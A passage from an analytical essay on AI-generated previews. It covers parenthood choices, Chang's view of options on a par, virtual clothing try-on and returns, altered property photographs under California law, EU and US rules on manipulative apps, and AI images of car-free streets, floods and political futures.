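Paul twice considers a case in which a person's perfect duplicate has a child and reports back to her. In a footnote, Paul writes that the duplicate probably couldn't tell the person what having a child is like. Later in the article, Paul accepts that the person could use decision theory if the duplicate told her what value to assign to each outcome. Paul dismisses the case as science fiction, but it supports Dougherty and colleagues' distinction between knowing what an experience is like and knowing how good it is. An ideal preview would need to report correctly how much the viewer would value having a child, but it wouldn't have to make her feel what a parent feels.

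The closest AI equivalent that Villiger discusses is a digital twin, a language model trained further on one person's data. In theory, developers could have the twin "become a parent", let the model change accordingly, and invite the person to chat with it. Villiger cites Future You as an example of the general idea. An accurate twin is far from feasible, partly because how parenthood changes someone depends on which child she has. Villiger also sees no reason to expect talking to software that imitates a parent to work better than talking to a real parent who used to be like the person deciding.

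A more ambitious designer might try to simulate the experience itself, in virtual reality so convincing that the viewer grows attached to a simulated child. If her values stayed the same, the simulation would leave out much of what makes parenthood transformative. If she came to love the child, the preview would have changed her before she made the choice, and the designer would have helped shape the values she used to decide. She would also face the ignorance Paul describes when deciding whether to enter the simulation, and leaving it might feel like a bereavement. Some philosophers argue that it is wrong to put people through a simulation this convincing if it would be wrong to put them through the real event.

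This dilemma is less of a problem for modest previews. A weekend with a friend's baby may change a person slightly, but nobody thinks this disqualifies her from deciding whether to have children. Many consequences of parenthood, such as the cost of childcare or which parent gives up work, also matter to people in much the same way before and after they have a child. A preview can show her these consequences, and she can judge them by her current values. To learn how her values might change, she would do better to ask a range of parents, including some who regret having children.

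### When the options are on a par

Ruth Chang doubts that Paul's cases cause any special trouble for theories of rational choice, and thinks experiences nobody can foresee at all are very rare. Her own objection concerns choices that more information can't settle.

*Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) uses dessert to show that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. A diner tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier than the other. The waiter then adds whipped cream to the pie. She agrees that this improves the pie, but she may still find it neither better nor worse than the sorbet. If she does, the original pie and the sorbet were not equal, because any improvement to an equally tasty pie would have made it tastier than the sorbet. A single number for each dessert can't represent her judgements, because u(pie) = u(sorbet) and u(pie with cream) > u(pie)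 together imply u(pie with cream) > u(sorbet).

Options that are "on a par" are similar in overall value but very different in kind. A career in law and a career in philosophy may be on a par, and a somewhat higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang gives the choice between having children and devoting oneself to a career as another possible case. Tossing a coin between equal options is fine, but Chang thinks it is a mistake to do so between options on a par.

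In Chang's view, the person can instead commit. By putting her will behind some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gives herself a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. Otherwise she can drift, for example by taking the easiest path or the one that will please her parents, as Chang suggests many law students do.

Other philosophers think that hard choices are hard because people don't know enough, or because words like "better" are vague. Chang answers the first group that the diner can hardly be wrong about what tastes better to her now, and that any small error disappears if the waiter adds more cream. This is persuasive for desserts, but a woman comparing parenthood with a career could easily be wrong about how she will feel in ten years. If a small improvement to one option doesn't settle her choice, that may just be because her estimates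 of both are rough. Chang accepts that hard choices often involve uncertainty too, and that it is harder to be sure that options are on a par when the stakes are high.

### Chang's tool, and a reply on behalf of previews

Chang leads a project at Oxford to build software that recognises hard choices. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports her view that AI distorts people's values when it forces a ranking on options that are on a par, and that it should present such choices to people instead. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, the project began as a one-year effort with simplified models. It includes a prototype app for personal decisions. A user enters a choice, and the app identifies whether it is hard, takes her through the values at stake and prompts her to say what she might commit to.

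The exercises take hours, according to Science News, far longer than the conversations in the life-paths trial. Some users may find that they aren't ready to commit, and Chang thinks it can be rational for them to wait. But someone who waits too long to decide about pregnancy may no longer be able to conceive.

The app will have trouble recognising parity from people's past choices. As Villiger points out, someone who has committed to tennis over football chooses tennis every time, just like someone who always preferred it. The app could ask about small improvements, as Chang does with the pie, but it would still have to find out whether the user's answers reflect parity or a lack of information.

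A couple may believe that life with and without children would be about equally good for them because they know little about either. An accurate preview of an ordinary week might show them that one is clearly better, in which case they would not need to commit to either. Chang does not object to information as such, and welcomes the idea of a career app that would tell users what percentage of people like them had succeeded in each profession.

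Information also matters after someone has found that her options are on a par. If she commits to philosophy for its intellectual excitement, her reason depends on her belief that the job is exciting. A preview could test that belief if it were based on how real philosophers spend their working weeks rather than on her hopes.

Villiger thinks that a conversation with AI can help people commit by prompting them to think of reasons or suggesting some that they adopt as their own. Simply doing what the software recommended would not be a commitment. Likewise, someone who chooses a career because a vivid video preview of it was appealing may be drifting rather than committing, even if she feels unusually determined. A few days later, without replaying the video, a designer could ask her what she is committing to and why she wants it.

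## Previews of clothes and homes for sale, and the law

Previews of clothes are much easier to judge than previews of parenthood. Someone buying a coat already knows what it is like to wear one, and a few days after ordering it she can compare the preview with how the coat looks on her. If it disappoints her, she can usually send it back. Shops record these returns, so they have evidence that surgeons and careers advisers lack about whether previews help people choose.

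### What a try-on picture shows

Virtual try-on software uses a photograph of a shopper and one of a garment to generate a picture of the shopper wearing the garment. OpenAI announced on 1 October in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) that clothing and accessory listings in ChatGPT would have a "Try on" button that works from a selfie. In *Virtual try on launches on ChatGPT*, Walk-Morris (2026) describes the feature as another step in OpenAI's effort to attract shoppers and retailers.

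An AI-generated preview can show a shopper whether a green coat goes with her hair, but it is less reliable on details. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026), a test built from about 100,000 pairs of high-resolution images, found that leading models often add small features that the garment doesn't have, so a pocket in the picture may not be on the real coat.

Fit is even harder to preview, because it depends on the measurements of both the garment and the wearer. Tailors call the difference between them ease. A jacket that measures 104 cm around the chest has 4 cm of ease on a woman whose chest measures 100 cm, and none on a woman whose chest measures 104 cm. The software can't get either measurement from a selfie and a product photograph, so it draws a jacket that looks plausible.

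In *FitVTON*, Ning, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting errors. They photographed ten people of different builds in 14 medium-sized garments, generated pictures of the same combinations, and had an AI model score from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched the real fit. One of the programs they tested was Nano Banana, the image editor that aged participants' faces in the life-paths trial. For tops, it scored 3.75 for avoiding visible flaws such as unnatural wrinkles, but 2.91 for showing how tight or loose the garment was. For trousers and other lower-body garments, the scores were 2.98 and 2.13. Even when the researchers typed in the body and garment sizes, Nano Banana gave different bodies much the same "neutral fit".

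Ning's team thinks one cause is that the usual training photographs show tall, slim professional models. They used physics software to simulate how cloth falls on 16 body shapes, then trained the FLUX.1 Kontext editor on the results. Their version scored higher overall than Nano Banana (3.08 to 2.82), but it still works from descriptions such as "tall, plus-sized" rather than measurements in centimetres.

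*FitControler* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user select a slim, regular or loose fit, which the software draws. This is useful for trying out a style. But the fit is an instruction to the software, like the profession in a future-self preview, so a picture of a loose shirt is no evidence that the shirt would be loose on the user.

Google makes a stronger claim for one of its try-on tools than for another. In *About apparel virtual try-on*, which covers a feature that shows clothes on photographs of real models, Google claims its AI can accurately display how a garment drapes, clings and stretches. For the tool that uses a shopper's own photograph, it promises only a "helpful vibe check" and tells shoppers to choose their size from size charts and reviews, regardless of the picture. The more modest description is easier to believe because drape depends on the weight and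 stretch of the cloth, which a product photograph shows only indirectly. *OpenVTON-Bench* also does not test drape.

### A field experiment on fit

The best evidence on purchases and returns comes from an older tool that did ask for measurements. Gallino and Moreno (2018), in *The Value of Fit Information in Online Retail*, ran randomised experiments at a large Latin American clothing retailer. Only some of the shoppers who looked at certain women's garments could use a virtual fitting room. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Value of Certainty*, shoppers entered their measurements to create a virtual mannequin and could give it their own skin tone and hairstyle. The tool also recommended a size.

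Shoppers with access to the tool bought more and returned less. *Leveraging Virtual Online Change Rooms to Increase Profitability* reports that the share of visitors who bought something rose by 6.4% and the value of orders by 1.6%. Ferguson, Shang and Galbreth (2018), in *View from Academia*, report that the tool reduced the probability of an item being returned by about 5%. With it, shoppers also ordered the same garment in several sizes to try on at home at least 25% less often. Gallino says many online retailers face return rates of 40% or 50%. If the 5% is a relative reduction, it would lower a 40% return rate to 38%.

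The online appendix reports a more impressive figure, but it deserves less weight. In the second study, shoppers with access to the tool bought 385,384 items, 22% more than the 315,050 bought by those without. These are totals, so the gap also depends on the size of each group, and the statistical test in the appendix assumes that the groups were equal in size. Fewer than 4% of the items were garments that the tool could display, and for those the gap was smaller, at 17%. Gallino and Moreno argue that the tool also increased sales of other products, which is possible, but a larger group with access would produce the same pattern.

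The experiment can't show how much the mannequin mattered, since the size recommendation may have caused most of the effect. A newer trial suggests that advice on fit can reduce returns without a try-on picture. Nordqvist (2026), in *Fit prompts reduced returns in an apparel retail experiment*, describes a six-week randomised test covering 112,473 transactions that a machine-learning model had flagged as likely to end in a return. A prompt about fit reduced returns by three percentage points, or 15.6%, which implies a fall from about 19% to 16%. The researchers found no evidence that the prompt reduced sales or customer satisfaction. The effect looks larger than Gallino and Moreno's, but it applies only to purchases flagged as likely to be returned, where there was more room for a reduction.

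### How returns separate informing from selling

A preview that informs should lower the return rate, which is the number of items returned divided by the number sold. Some people who would have been disappointed see that the coat doesn't suit them and don't order it. A preview that only persuades brings in extra buyers who are no better suited to the coat than the existing ones. If S is the number of items sold without the preview, R the number returned, N the number of extra sales and r the return rate among the extra buyers, then

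new return rate = (R + r × N) / (S + N)

This is higher than the old rate whenever r is higher than R/S. If r equals R/S, sales and returns rise by the same proportion and the rate stays the same.

In an invented example, a shop sells 100 coats without a preview and gets 20 back. An informative preview deters 12 of the 20 buyers who would have returned the coat and attracts 15 new buyers, two of whom return it. A persuasive preview deters nobody and attracts 30 new buyers, 12 of whom return the coat.

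| | Sold | Returned | Return rate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| Informative preview | 103 | 10 | 10% | 93 |
| Persuasive preview | 130 | 32 | 25% | 98 |

Customers buy and keep more coats with the persuasive preview, so a shop that looked only at sales would choose it. But if the shop earns $20 on each coat that a customer keeps and loses $10 on each return, it makes $1,760 with the informative preview and $1,640 with the persuasive one. If returns cost it nothing, it makes $1,860 with the informative preview and $1,960 with the persuasive one. Costly returns therefore give clothes shops a commercial reason to inform their customers. A seller whose customers can't return anything doesn't have that reason.

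The return rate is still an imperfect measure. Some people keep a coat they dislike because returning it is a nuisance, which hides some of the harm done by persuasion. The rate can also fall because people stop ordering three sizes and returning two, even though they choose the same coat as before. And it leaves out people who would have loved a coat but didn't order it because the picture was unflattering. A shop could look for such mistakes by offering a free home trial to a random sample of people who decided against a coat.

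### Results for generative try-on

Few published randomized tests of generative try-on report both sales and returns. The vendor looksy.tech describes one by the fashion retailer DIDI, in which offering the tool cut returns by 13.1% and raised the share of shoppers who bought something by 3.5%. An informative preview would be expected to have both effects, but looksy.tech has an interest in the result and does not say how many people took part.

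Other company figures are harder to interpret. Menzel and Rascher's *Fitting the future* (2026) describes a selfie-based tool that Google Cloud built with Breuninger, a German fashion company. During a six-week test, shoppers who used the tool were more likely to buy than shoppers who didn't. But people who upload a selfie are probably keener to buy already, and the article gives no figures for returns. EMARKETER's *Retailers rely on virtual try-on to curb returns, boost conversions* quotes a director of the fashion retailer Zalando, who said returns fell by 40% after a test in 2023. According to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Can AI finally solve the costly problem of online clothing returns?* (2026), Zalando predicts fit from detailed body measurements and 3D scans of clothes, while Zara uses generative AI to show outfits on an avatar. Because the methods differ, success with Zalando's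 would tell us little about Zara's.

Whether a preview reduces returns seems to depend on how accurately it shows size. Hayati, Chen and Everdingen (2025), in *The Influence of Augmented Reality on Consumers' Product Returns in Online Retailing*, used retail data and two laboratory experiments to study augmented reality, which adds a virtual product to a live camera view. They found that it could reduce returns when it showed a product's size accurately. When it didn't, it inflated people's expectations and the results were mixed. *'Unrealistic expectations' on AI visuals could drive higher returns* (Abdulla, 2026) reports a similar concern about AI in product search. Since most generative try-on images do not measure fit, they may not reduce returns as much as a tool based on measurements.

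### An honest preview can cost sales

Even an accurate preview may reduce sales of some products. *How Fit-Revealing Interfaces Reshape Online Demand* (2026) presents an economic model of tools that show how a product would look on a shopper's body or in her room. She can learn from reviews whether a cabinet is well made, but not how it would look in her room.

In a simplified version, a cabinet is worth v to a shopper after she has read the reviews and subtracted the price, plus or minus 10 with equal chances, depending on how it looks in her room. If v is 4, every shopper buys without a preview because she expects to gain 4. With an accurate preview, the half who learn that the cabinet is worth −6 to them don't buy. If v is −4, nobody buys without a preview, but half do with one. If v is 15, everyone buys either way, so there is little reason to use the preview.

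The researchers fitted their full model to sales on a large retail platform with a tool for placing products in a room. Using a simulation rather than an experiment, they estimate that such tools increase market share by 3.94% on average, with the largest gains for products such as cabinets, whose value depends on the room. By the model's logic, a shop that judged previews by sales alone might remove them from well-reviewed products, even if the previews were preventing many mistaken purchases.

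### Furnishing an empty house

House buyers can't return a purchase the way clothes buyers can, and a mistake costs them far more. Sellers have long hired furniture to make a home more appealing, a practice called staging. Software can now add a sofa to a photograph of an empty room, but it can also remove a crack in the wall or a power line outside the window.

A picture of a furnished room can help a buyer judge what would fit there, but only if the furniture is drawn to scale. In a room three metres wide, a two-metre sofa leaves one metre free. If the software draws the sofa 1.6 metres long, the space left over looks 40% wider than it is. The picture also shows furniture the buyer doesn't own, so it is less useful to her than one showing her own sofa in the room.

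In 2015 Mark Lane, Michael Seiler and Vicky Seiler published an experiment in which 820 home buyers took virtual tours of a house with different wall colours and furniture. Neutral walls and attractive furniture made buyers rate the house as more liveable, but did not reliably change how much they would pay. This fits research showing that people often find vivid messages more impressive without being more influenced by them. None of the buyers was spending real money, and the experiment could not show whether better pictures persuade more people to visit a house.

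Buyers who visit a home can spot many of the errors in a picture, such as a room that looks bigger than it is. For them, the main harm from misleading staging is a wasted afternoon. The harm is much greater when someone buys without visiting, or when the software has removed from the picture a defect that a visitor might also miss, such as a damp patch now behind a wardrobe.

### California's rule on altered photographs

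California has required disclosure of digitally altered images in property advertisements since 1 January 2026. State of California's *California AB 723* (2025) applies to estate agents and brokers, and to anyone acting on their behalf. According to California Department of Real Estate's *Real Estate-Related 2025 End-of-Year Chaptered Bill Summaries*, an agent who uses such an image to advertise a property for sale must do two things:

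- state that the image has been altered, in a reasonably conspicuous notice on the image or next to it
- provide a link or QR code to a public web page that includes the original image and clearly identifies it

If the advertisement is on a website, the original must appear there too, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. The Real Deal (2026) reports that the law also covers brochures and affects photography firms and the listing services that supply sites such as Zillow. The Beverly Hills Courier (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States and notes that failure to disclose is a criminal offence. The state's existing property law makes wilful violations a crime.

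An early version of the bill, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defined an altered image as one in which editing software or AI had added, removed or changed elements such as furniture, appliances or walls. The definition excluded lighting adjustments. The law covers homes for sale, and the committee has since considered a bill that would extend it to homes for rent.

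The duty to show the original is much more useful than the notice alone. A buyer who reads "digitally altered" can't tell whether the change is to a lamp or a load-bearing wall, but she can if she sees both pictures. However, the rule doesn't help when an unedited photograph misleads, for example because it was taken with a wide-angle lens or from the only window that doesn't overlook the motorway. It also can't be applied to a preview of a student's future, because there is no original photograph to compare it with.

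### A career app that a college pays for

No similar rule covers previews in general, so they fall under broader laws. Suppose a free app offers to show school-leavers their future selves. A private college pays the app's owner for each student who enrols, and the app shows every user as a happy graduate of that college. Of every 100 people who enrol, 55 graduate and 30 find work in their field. The app contains no mention of the payments or these figures.

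In the European Union, the most serious charge would come under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has banned certain kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the ban, although the guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. A regulator would have to establish four things.

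The ban applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy. The happy graduate isn't subliminal, because the user can see and hear her. The better argument is that the app is deceptive, since it looks like neutral careers guidance but shows only one college and only its successes. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that anyone meant to deceive, according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the draft guidelines. The college could reply that it was simply advertising. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines accept that personalised advertising is not inherently manipulative, provided that it complies with other laws.

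**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting what people do. The European Parliament's amendments broadened the Commission's original proposal, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and the final text covers harmful effects that nobody intended. Freshfields adds that the effect need only be likely. A fee for each enrolment would be good evidence that distortion was the objective.

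The distortion must come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A school-leaver who has met only happy graduates in the app could easily overestimate her 55% chance of graduating. But the app's owner could point out that the life-paths trial found only weak evidence that meeting a single future self steers people towards its option. A regulator would do better to test this app directly, for instance by asking users and non-users how many of every 100 students they think graduate.

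The technique must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to. Freshfields notes that this includes financial and psychological harm, so paying several years of fees for an unfinished degree could qualify. Buying an ugly coat would not. Privacy World (2025) reports that the guidelines also require a plausible or reasonably likely causal link between the distorted behaviour and the harm. The college might argue that many students who dropped out would have enrolled anyway.

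The ban could plausibly apply to the app, but that would not be easy to establish. The requirement of harm also means that the Act does not ban persuasion in itself. According to Arthur Cox, the guidelines' examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include some that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. By the same reasoning, a bank that showed customers their own aged faces to encourage sensible saving would be unlikely to breach Article 5.

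### The Act's disclosure duties

Article 50 of the AI Act requires less of companies but covers many more systems. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated images, sound, video and text in a way that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, but proposed no similar delay for the other two duties.

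The career app could easily comply by displaying the words "AI-generated simulation". It might not even need to label the video as a deepfake, because the Act uses that term for content that would falsely appear authentic, and a user who has just uploaded her photograph knows that she hasn't graduated. None of these duties would require the app to disclose that 45 in every 100 students don't finish. As Privacy World explains, the labelling duties apply in addition to the ban on manipulation, so a label would not make a manipulative app lawful.

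### Consumer law in Europe and the United States

Ordinary consumer law fits the example better. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead her to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, even if every statement in it is true. It can also be misleading to leave out important information she needs or to hide the fact that a message is commercial. If an app is aimed at school-leavers, the standard is the average school-leaver. The app seems to break these rules twice, by concealing the payments and by leaving out the students who drop out.

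American law is much the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices. Under the test it explained in 1983, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Its powers over non-profit colleges are limited, but it could act against a for-profit college or the company behind the app.

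The closest precedent concerns a statistic. In 2016 the FTC sued the for-profit DeVry University for advertising that 90% of its graduates who were actively looking for work had found jobs in their field within six months. DeVry settled for $100 million. The FTC could check the 90% claim against the university's records. A video of a happy graduate contains no number, so the agency would first have to show what viewers had concluded from it. A company that wants to exaggerate its students' prospects may therefore run less legal risk with a preview than with a false statistic, even if both leave students with the same mistaken belief.

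A more recent FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake testimonials, including AI-generated ones from people who don't exist. It would clearly apply if the college invented a former student and presented her as real. It is less clear whether a simulated future self counts as a testimonial, since the user knows this graduate doesn't exist yet.

### What labels leave untouched

A label can correct a false belief about where a picture came from or who paid for it. This helps when the false belief causes the harm, as when a buyer mistakes generated oak floors for real ones. A label helps much less when people already know the picture is artificial and are influenced by it anyway.

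Experiments give little reason to expect more from a simple label. As described earlier, labelling policy arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. In 2020 Elisa Danthinne, Francesca Giorgianni and Rachel Rodgers reviewed experiments on labels identifying fashion photographs as retouched, and found that the labels generally did not protect viewers' satisfaction with their own bodies.

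Disclosing who pays can even leave the people being advised worse off. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Software writes the career app's advice, but the app's owner might likewise feel freer to exaggerate after adding a line about sponsorship.

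These studies tested labels about the source of a message. AB 723 goes further by giving buyers the missing information. The equivalent for the college would be to state its record beside the video of the happy graduate: 55 of every 100 students graduate, and 30 find work in their field. The app could also show the other outcomes in proportion to how often they occur. The experiment with dialysis patients' ratings suggests that figures alone might be too weak to offset the video.

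## AI images of future streets and of political futures

*The urban right to AI* (2026) reports that generative models increasingly shape how planners and designers present the future of cities. Political campaigns have also used these models to picture the future of whole countries. A misleading preview of a coat costs one shopper some money, but if a misleading preview of a new law changes how people vote, it can affect millions of others, including many who never saw it.

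### Streets without cars

*AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (Dubey, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such pictures could win support for public transport in the United States. The researchers took Google's photographs of well-known streets, including part of the I-35 highway in Austin, Texas, and redesigned them for pedestrians and public transport. They used the "inpainting" feature of the image generator DALL-E 2, which replaces part of a photograph with new material that fits a written instruction.

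In the first study, 1,529 Americans read about an invented bill, which the researchers worded to sound ambitious and antagonistic. It would increase investment in public transport, improve and extend pavements, and build bus and bike lanes on major roads. After each proposal, everyone saw the same photograph of a street today. A randomly chosen third then read a short description of how the street would change, another third saw a simple cartoon of the change, and the rest saw an AI image of it. The researchers did not tell this group that AI had made the pictures. The study took each participant about two minutes.

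A second study, with 1,600 people, used new pictures from a different generator, Stable Diffusion, and added two questions. All ratings in the table are on scales from 1 to 10.

| | Text | Cartoon | AI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill (study 1) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Support among Republicans (study 1) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition (study 1) | 18 of 102 | 12 of 72 | 27 of 83 |
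| "Helped me imagine the outcome" (study 2) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| "Would improve my life" (study 2) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The AI images raised support by one point compared with text, or about 0.3 standard deviations, while the cartoons raised it by 0.6 points. The AI images therefore added only 0.4 points over the cartoons (p = 0.036). That is about 0.13 standard deviations, close to the average for good still pictures in research on shopping. The researchers acknowledge that the AI images differed from the cartoons in more than realism. The second study confirmed the overall result.

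The AI images seem to have worked about equally well across parties, which is notable for such a divisive subject. Compared with text, they raised support by 1.1 points among Republicans, and the reported averages imply a rise of about 0.9 among everyone else. Dubey and colleagues call the method particularly effective among Republicans, who usually oppose such policies, but that is true only in comparison with the cartoons. The Republican groups were also small, and in the second study some of the differences among Republicans were not significant.

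In *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary on the experiment, Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) write that the simple illustrations raised Republican support too, but the figures show no such rise. They also ask what made the AI images successful. It could have been the colours, the people or the story, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### What the pictures left out

Rachit Dubey told MIT Sloan that "maybe people just don't know how good it could be" to live with fewer cars. This is a reasonable argument for previews. Someone who has only known I-35 as a highway may struggle to picture it with trees and a tram, and may underestimate how much she would like it.

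But as with other previews, the software drew what its instructions described, whether or not the bill would produce it. The pictures arguably showed more than the bill provided for, since bus lanes and wider pavements do not by themselves remove all the cars. They also left out what the change would cost, who would pay, and where the traffic would go. Nor can a still picture show how much longer a journey would take. If a commuter's 25-minute drive each way became a 40-minute bus journey, she would lose half an hour a day, or about 110 hours over 220 working days.

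People who saw the AI images nevertheless expected the bill to improve their own lives more than the other groups did. They may have come to value such streets more or become more confident that the bill would deliver them, but the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

The comparison with the present was also uneven because the "after" picture was AI-generated, while the "before" picture was a real photograph that a passing camera car could have taken in bad weather.

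According to CarSifu, some opponents see such schemes as a restriction on movement and a "war on cars". A matched image made by opponents would use the same street, camera angle and software, and would be as plausible as the supporters' picture. In Austin, it might show an August afternoon at 38°C, with people waiting for a bus in a strip of shade, an empty bike lane, a line of cars stuck on the next street, and a plumber carrying a boiler from the nearest parking space. A burning, deserted city would not be a fair match, because the supporters' picture is optimistic but not absurd.

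Researchers could show one group the supporters' picture, another the opponents' and a third both. If each picture moved support by a similar amount in its own direction, the original result would mainly show that whoever chooses the picture can sway support. Dubey's team had help from people with a view on the matter. The project Better Streets AI supplied the prompts for the first set of images, and Rethink35, which campaigns against widening I-35, gave feedback on the second. The researchers thank both in the paper and say openly that they wanted to influence support for policy.

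### Floods on the user's own street

Some previews are meant to alarm people. This Climate Does Not Exist, a website that the Montreal AI institute Mila launched in 2021, lets users enter any address in Google Street View and see the place under floodwater, wildfire smoke or smog. The site suggests trying places that matter to them, such as a childhood home. The idea came from Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director. The designers hoped to overcome "psychological distancing", the tendency to see climate change as far away or far in the future.

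Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateGAN*, explain how the flood pictures work. One neural network, the Masker, estimates which parts of a photograph would be under water in a flood. A second, the Painter, fills those parts with water that reflects the sky and nearby buildings. For each point in the picture,

new photograph = m × painted water + (1 − m) × original photograph

where m is 1 if the Masker marks the point as flooded and 0 if it doesn't. Everything above the waterline therefore stays exactly as it was, which helps make the result convincing.

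Photographs of the same street before and during a flood are very rare, so the researchers built a virtual world of 1.5 square kilometres with video game software, flooded it with about a metre of water, and captured about 20,000 images from 2,000 viewpoints. They trained the Masker on these images and 5,540 ordinary street photographs, and the Painter on 1,200 photographs of real floods.

The picture doesn't show how likely the flood is. The Masker's only input is a photograph, so it has no information about the height of the land, the distance to a river or the local climate. A house on a hill and a house on a riverbank get much the same flood if their photographs look alike. If the yearly chance of flooding is 1 in 10,000 for the first house and 1 in 100 for the second, the chance of at least one flood over 30 years is 0.3% (1 − 0.9999³⁰) for the first and 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰) for the second.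 Users also can't control the depth of the water, because the researchers had no suitable collection of street scenes with heights in metres.

The project was at first more closely tied to forecasting. *Visualizing the Consequences of Climate Change Using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a prototype that would draw a flood at a location only if a climate model projected one there in 2050, though it would use a yes-or-no projection rather than a probability. The plan also included controls that would let users make decisions and see how the consequences changed.

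Tousignant (2021), in *This Climate Does Not Exist*, defends the finished site well. The site's name emphasises that the pictures are not real, and its point is that such disasters are already happening to people somewhere. On this view, the site shows how bad a flood is, and users need other sources to learn how likely one is. But a user who types in her own address may well take the result as a warning about her own house.

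Even an accurate local probability would not tell her how much a climate policy would help, because she would need the chance of a flood both with the policy and without it. If the policy kept the yearly chance at 1% instead of letting it rise to 1.5%, the chance of a flood over 30 years would be 26% instead of 36%, but the picture of her flooded kitchen would look the same.

Neither the paper nor the article reports a measured effect on what viewers believed or did. Schmidt and colleagues asked people only which of two pictures looked more like an actual flood, and they preferred ClimateGAN's to those from five other methods. Tousignant quotes people who tried a pilot version, one of whom felt both sad and motivated to act. Such comments can't show whether anyone's support for climate policy changed. The AI-written letters from 2050 described earlier made parents feel more for future people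 but didn't detectably change the parents' support for climate policy.

A site limited to places with a known risk could be more informative. BetaNYC's *FloodGen* generates street-level pictures of flooding in New York City, where 1.3 million people live in or directly beside the floodplain. It presents the pictures as a companion to maps of predicted flooding. A resident could then check her own block on the map, provided that the picture and the map show the same flood.

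### Films of life under an opponent

On 25 April 2023, hours after Joe Biden announced he would seek a second term, the Republican National Committee released a 30-second film called "Beat Biden". Thalen reports in *‘The train is coming off the tracks’* that the committee described it as an "AI-generated look into the country's possible future" if Biden won. CFR, the foreign policy think tank, calls it the first national campaign advertisement made entirely of AI-generated images.

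Press Herald (2023) describes scenes in the Republican video of China invading Taiwan, shuttered shops, and a mass of migrants crossing a river, while a voice announces that 500 regional banks have closed. Fortune (2024) also describes troops lining American streets. The voices imitate news reporters, so viewers hear the events as things that have already happened. The captions are phrased more cautiously, as questions such as "What if financial systems crumble?" Deseret News notes a small, faint notice in the corner that reads "Built entirely with AI imagery". According to The National (2023), the Democrats replied that the Republicans had to "make up" images because they couldn't argue with Biden's results.

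The film gives no reason to think that these disasters would be more likely under Biden than under a Republican. A voter choosing between two candidates needs to know whether the risks differ between them. If a banking crisis had a 5% chance under either candidate, then however frightening it looked, it would be no reason to prefer one over the other.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 elections, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). This was still less than 2% of all campaign ad spending, which the tracking firm AdImpact put at more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

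By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group, had found 220 AI-made videos, and more than 70% of them carried no notice about AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share may be higher. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group finds ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones.

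These totals are a poor measure of previews, because they include everything from AI-generated stock footage to invented speeches. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes ads from six contests. Most of the ads show an opponent doing or saying something that never happened, and none clearly depicts life after the election. The closest is an ad from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which the Tooth Fairy runs short of cash and complains that she can't afford to do her job in "Kathy Hochul's New York". Hochul was already governor, so the ad is a joke about current prices that implies they will continue. Campaigns seem to have used AI more to attack their opponents' characters than to picture the future.

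It is also unclear whether such ads work. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that they may backfire, since many Americans distrust AI. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be influenced by false content even when they recognise it as AI-made.

### How a public choice differs

A patient choosing an operation mainly needs to know how good each outcome would be for her. A voter is also choosing for other people. On the simplest view, the value of a policy a adds up its expected value for everyone it affects:

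value(a) = Σᵢ Σₒ p(o|a) × uᵢ(o)

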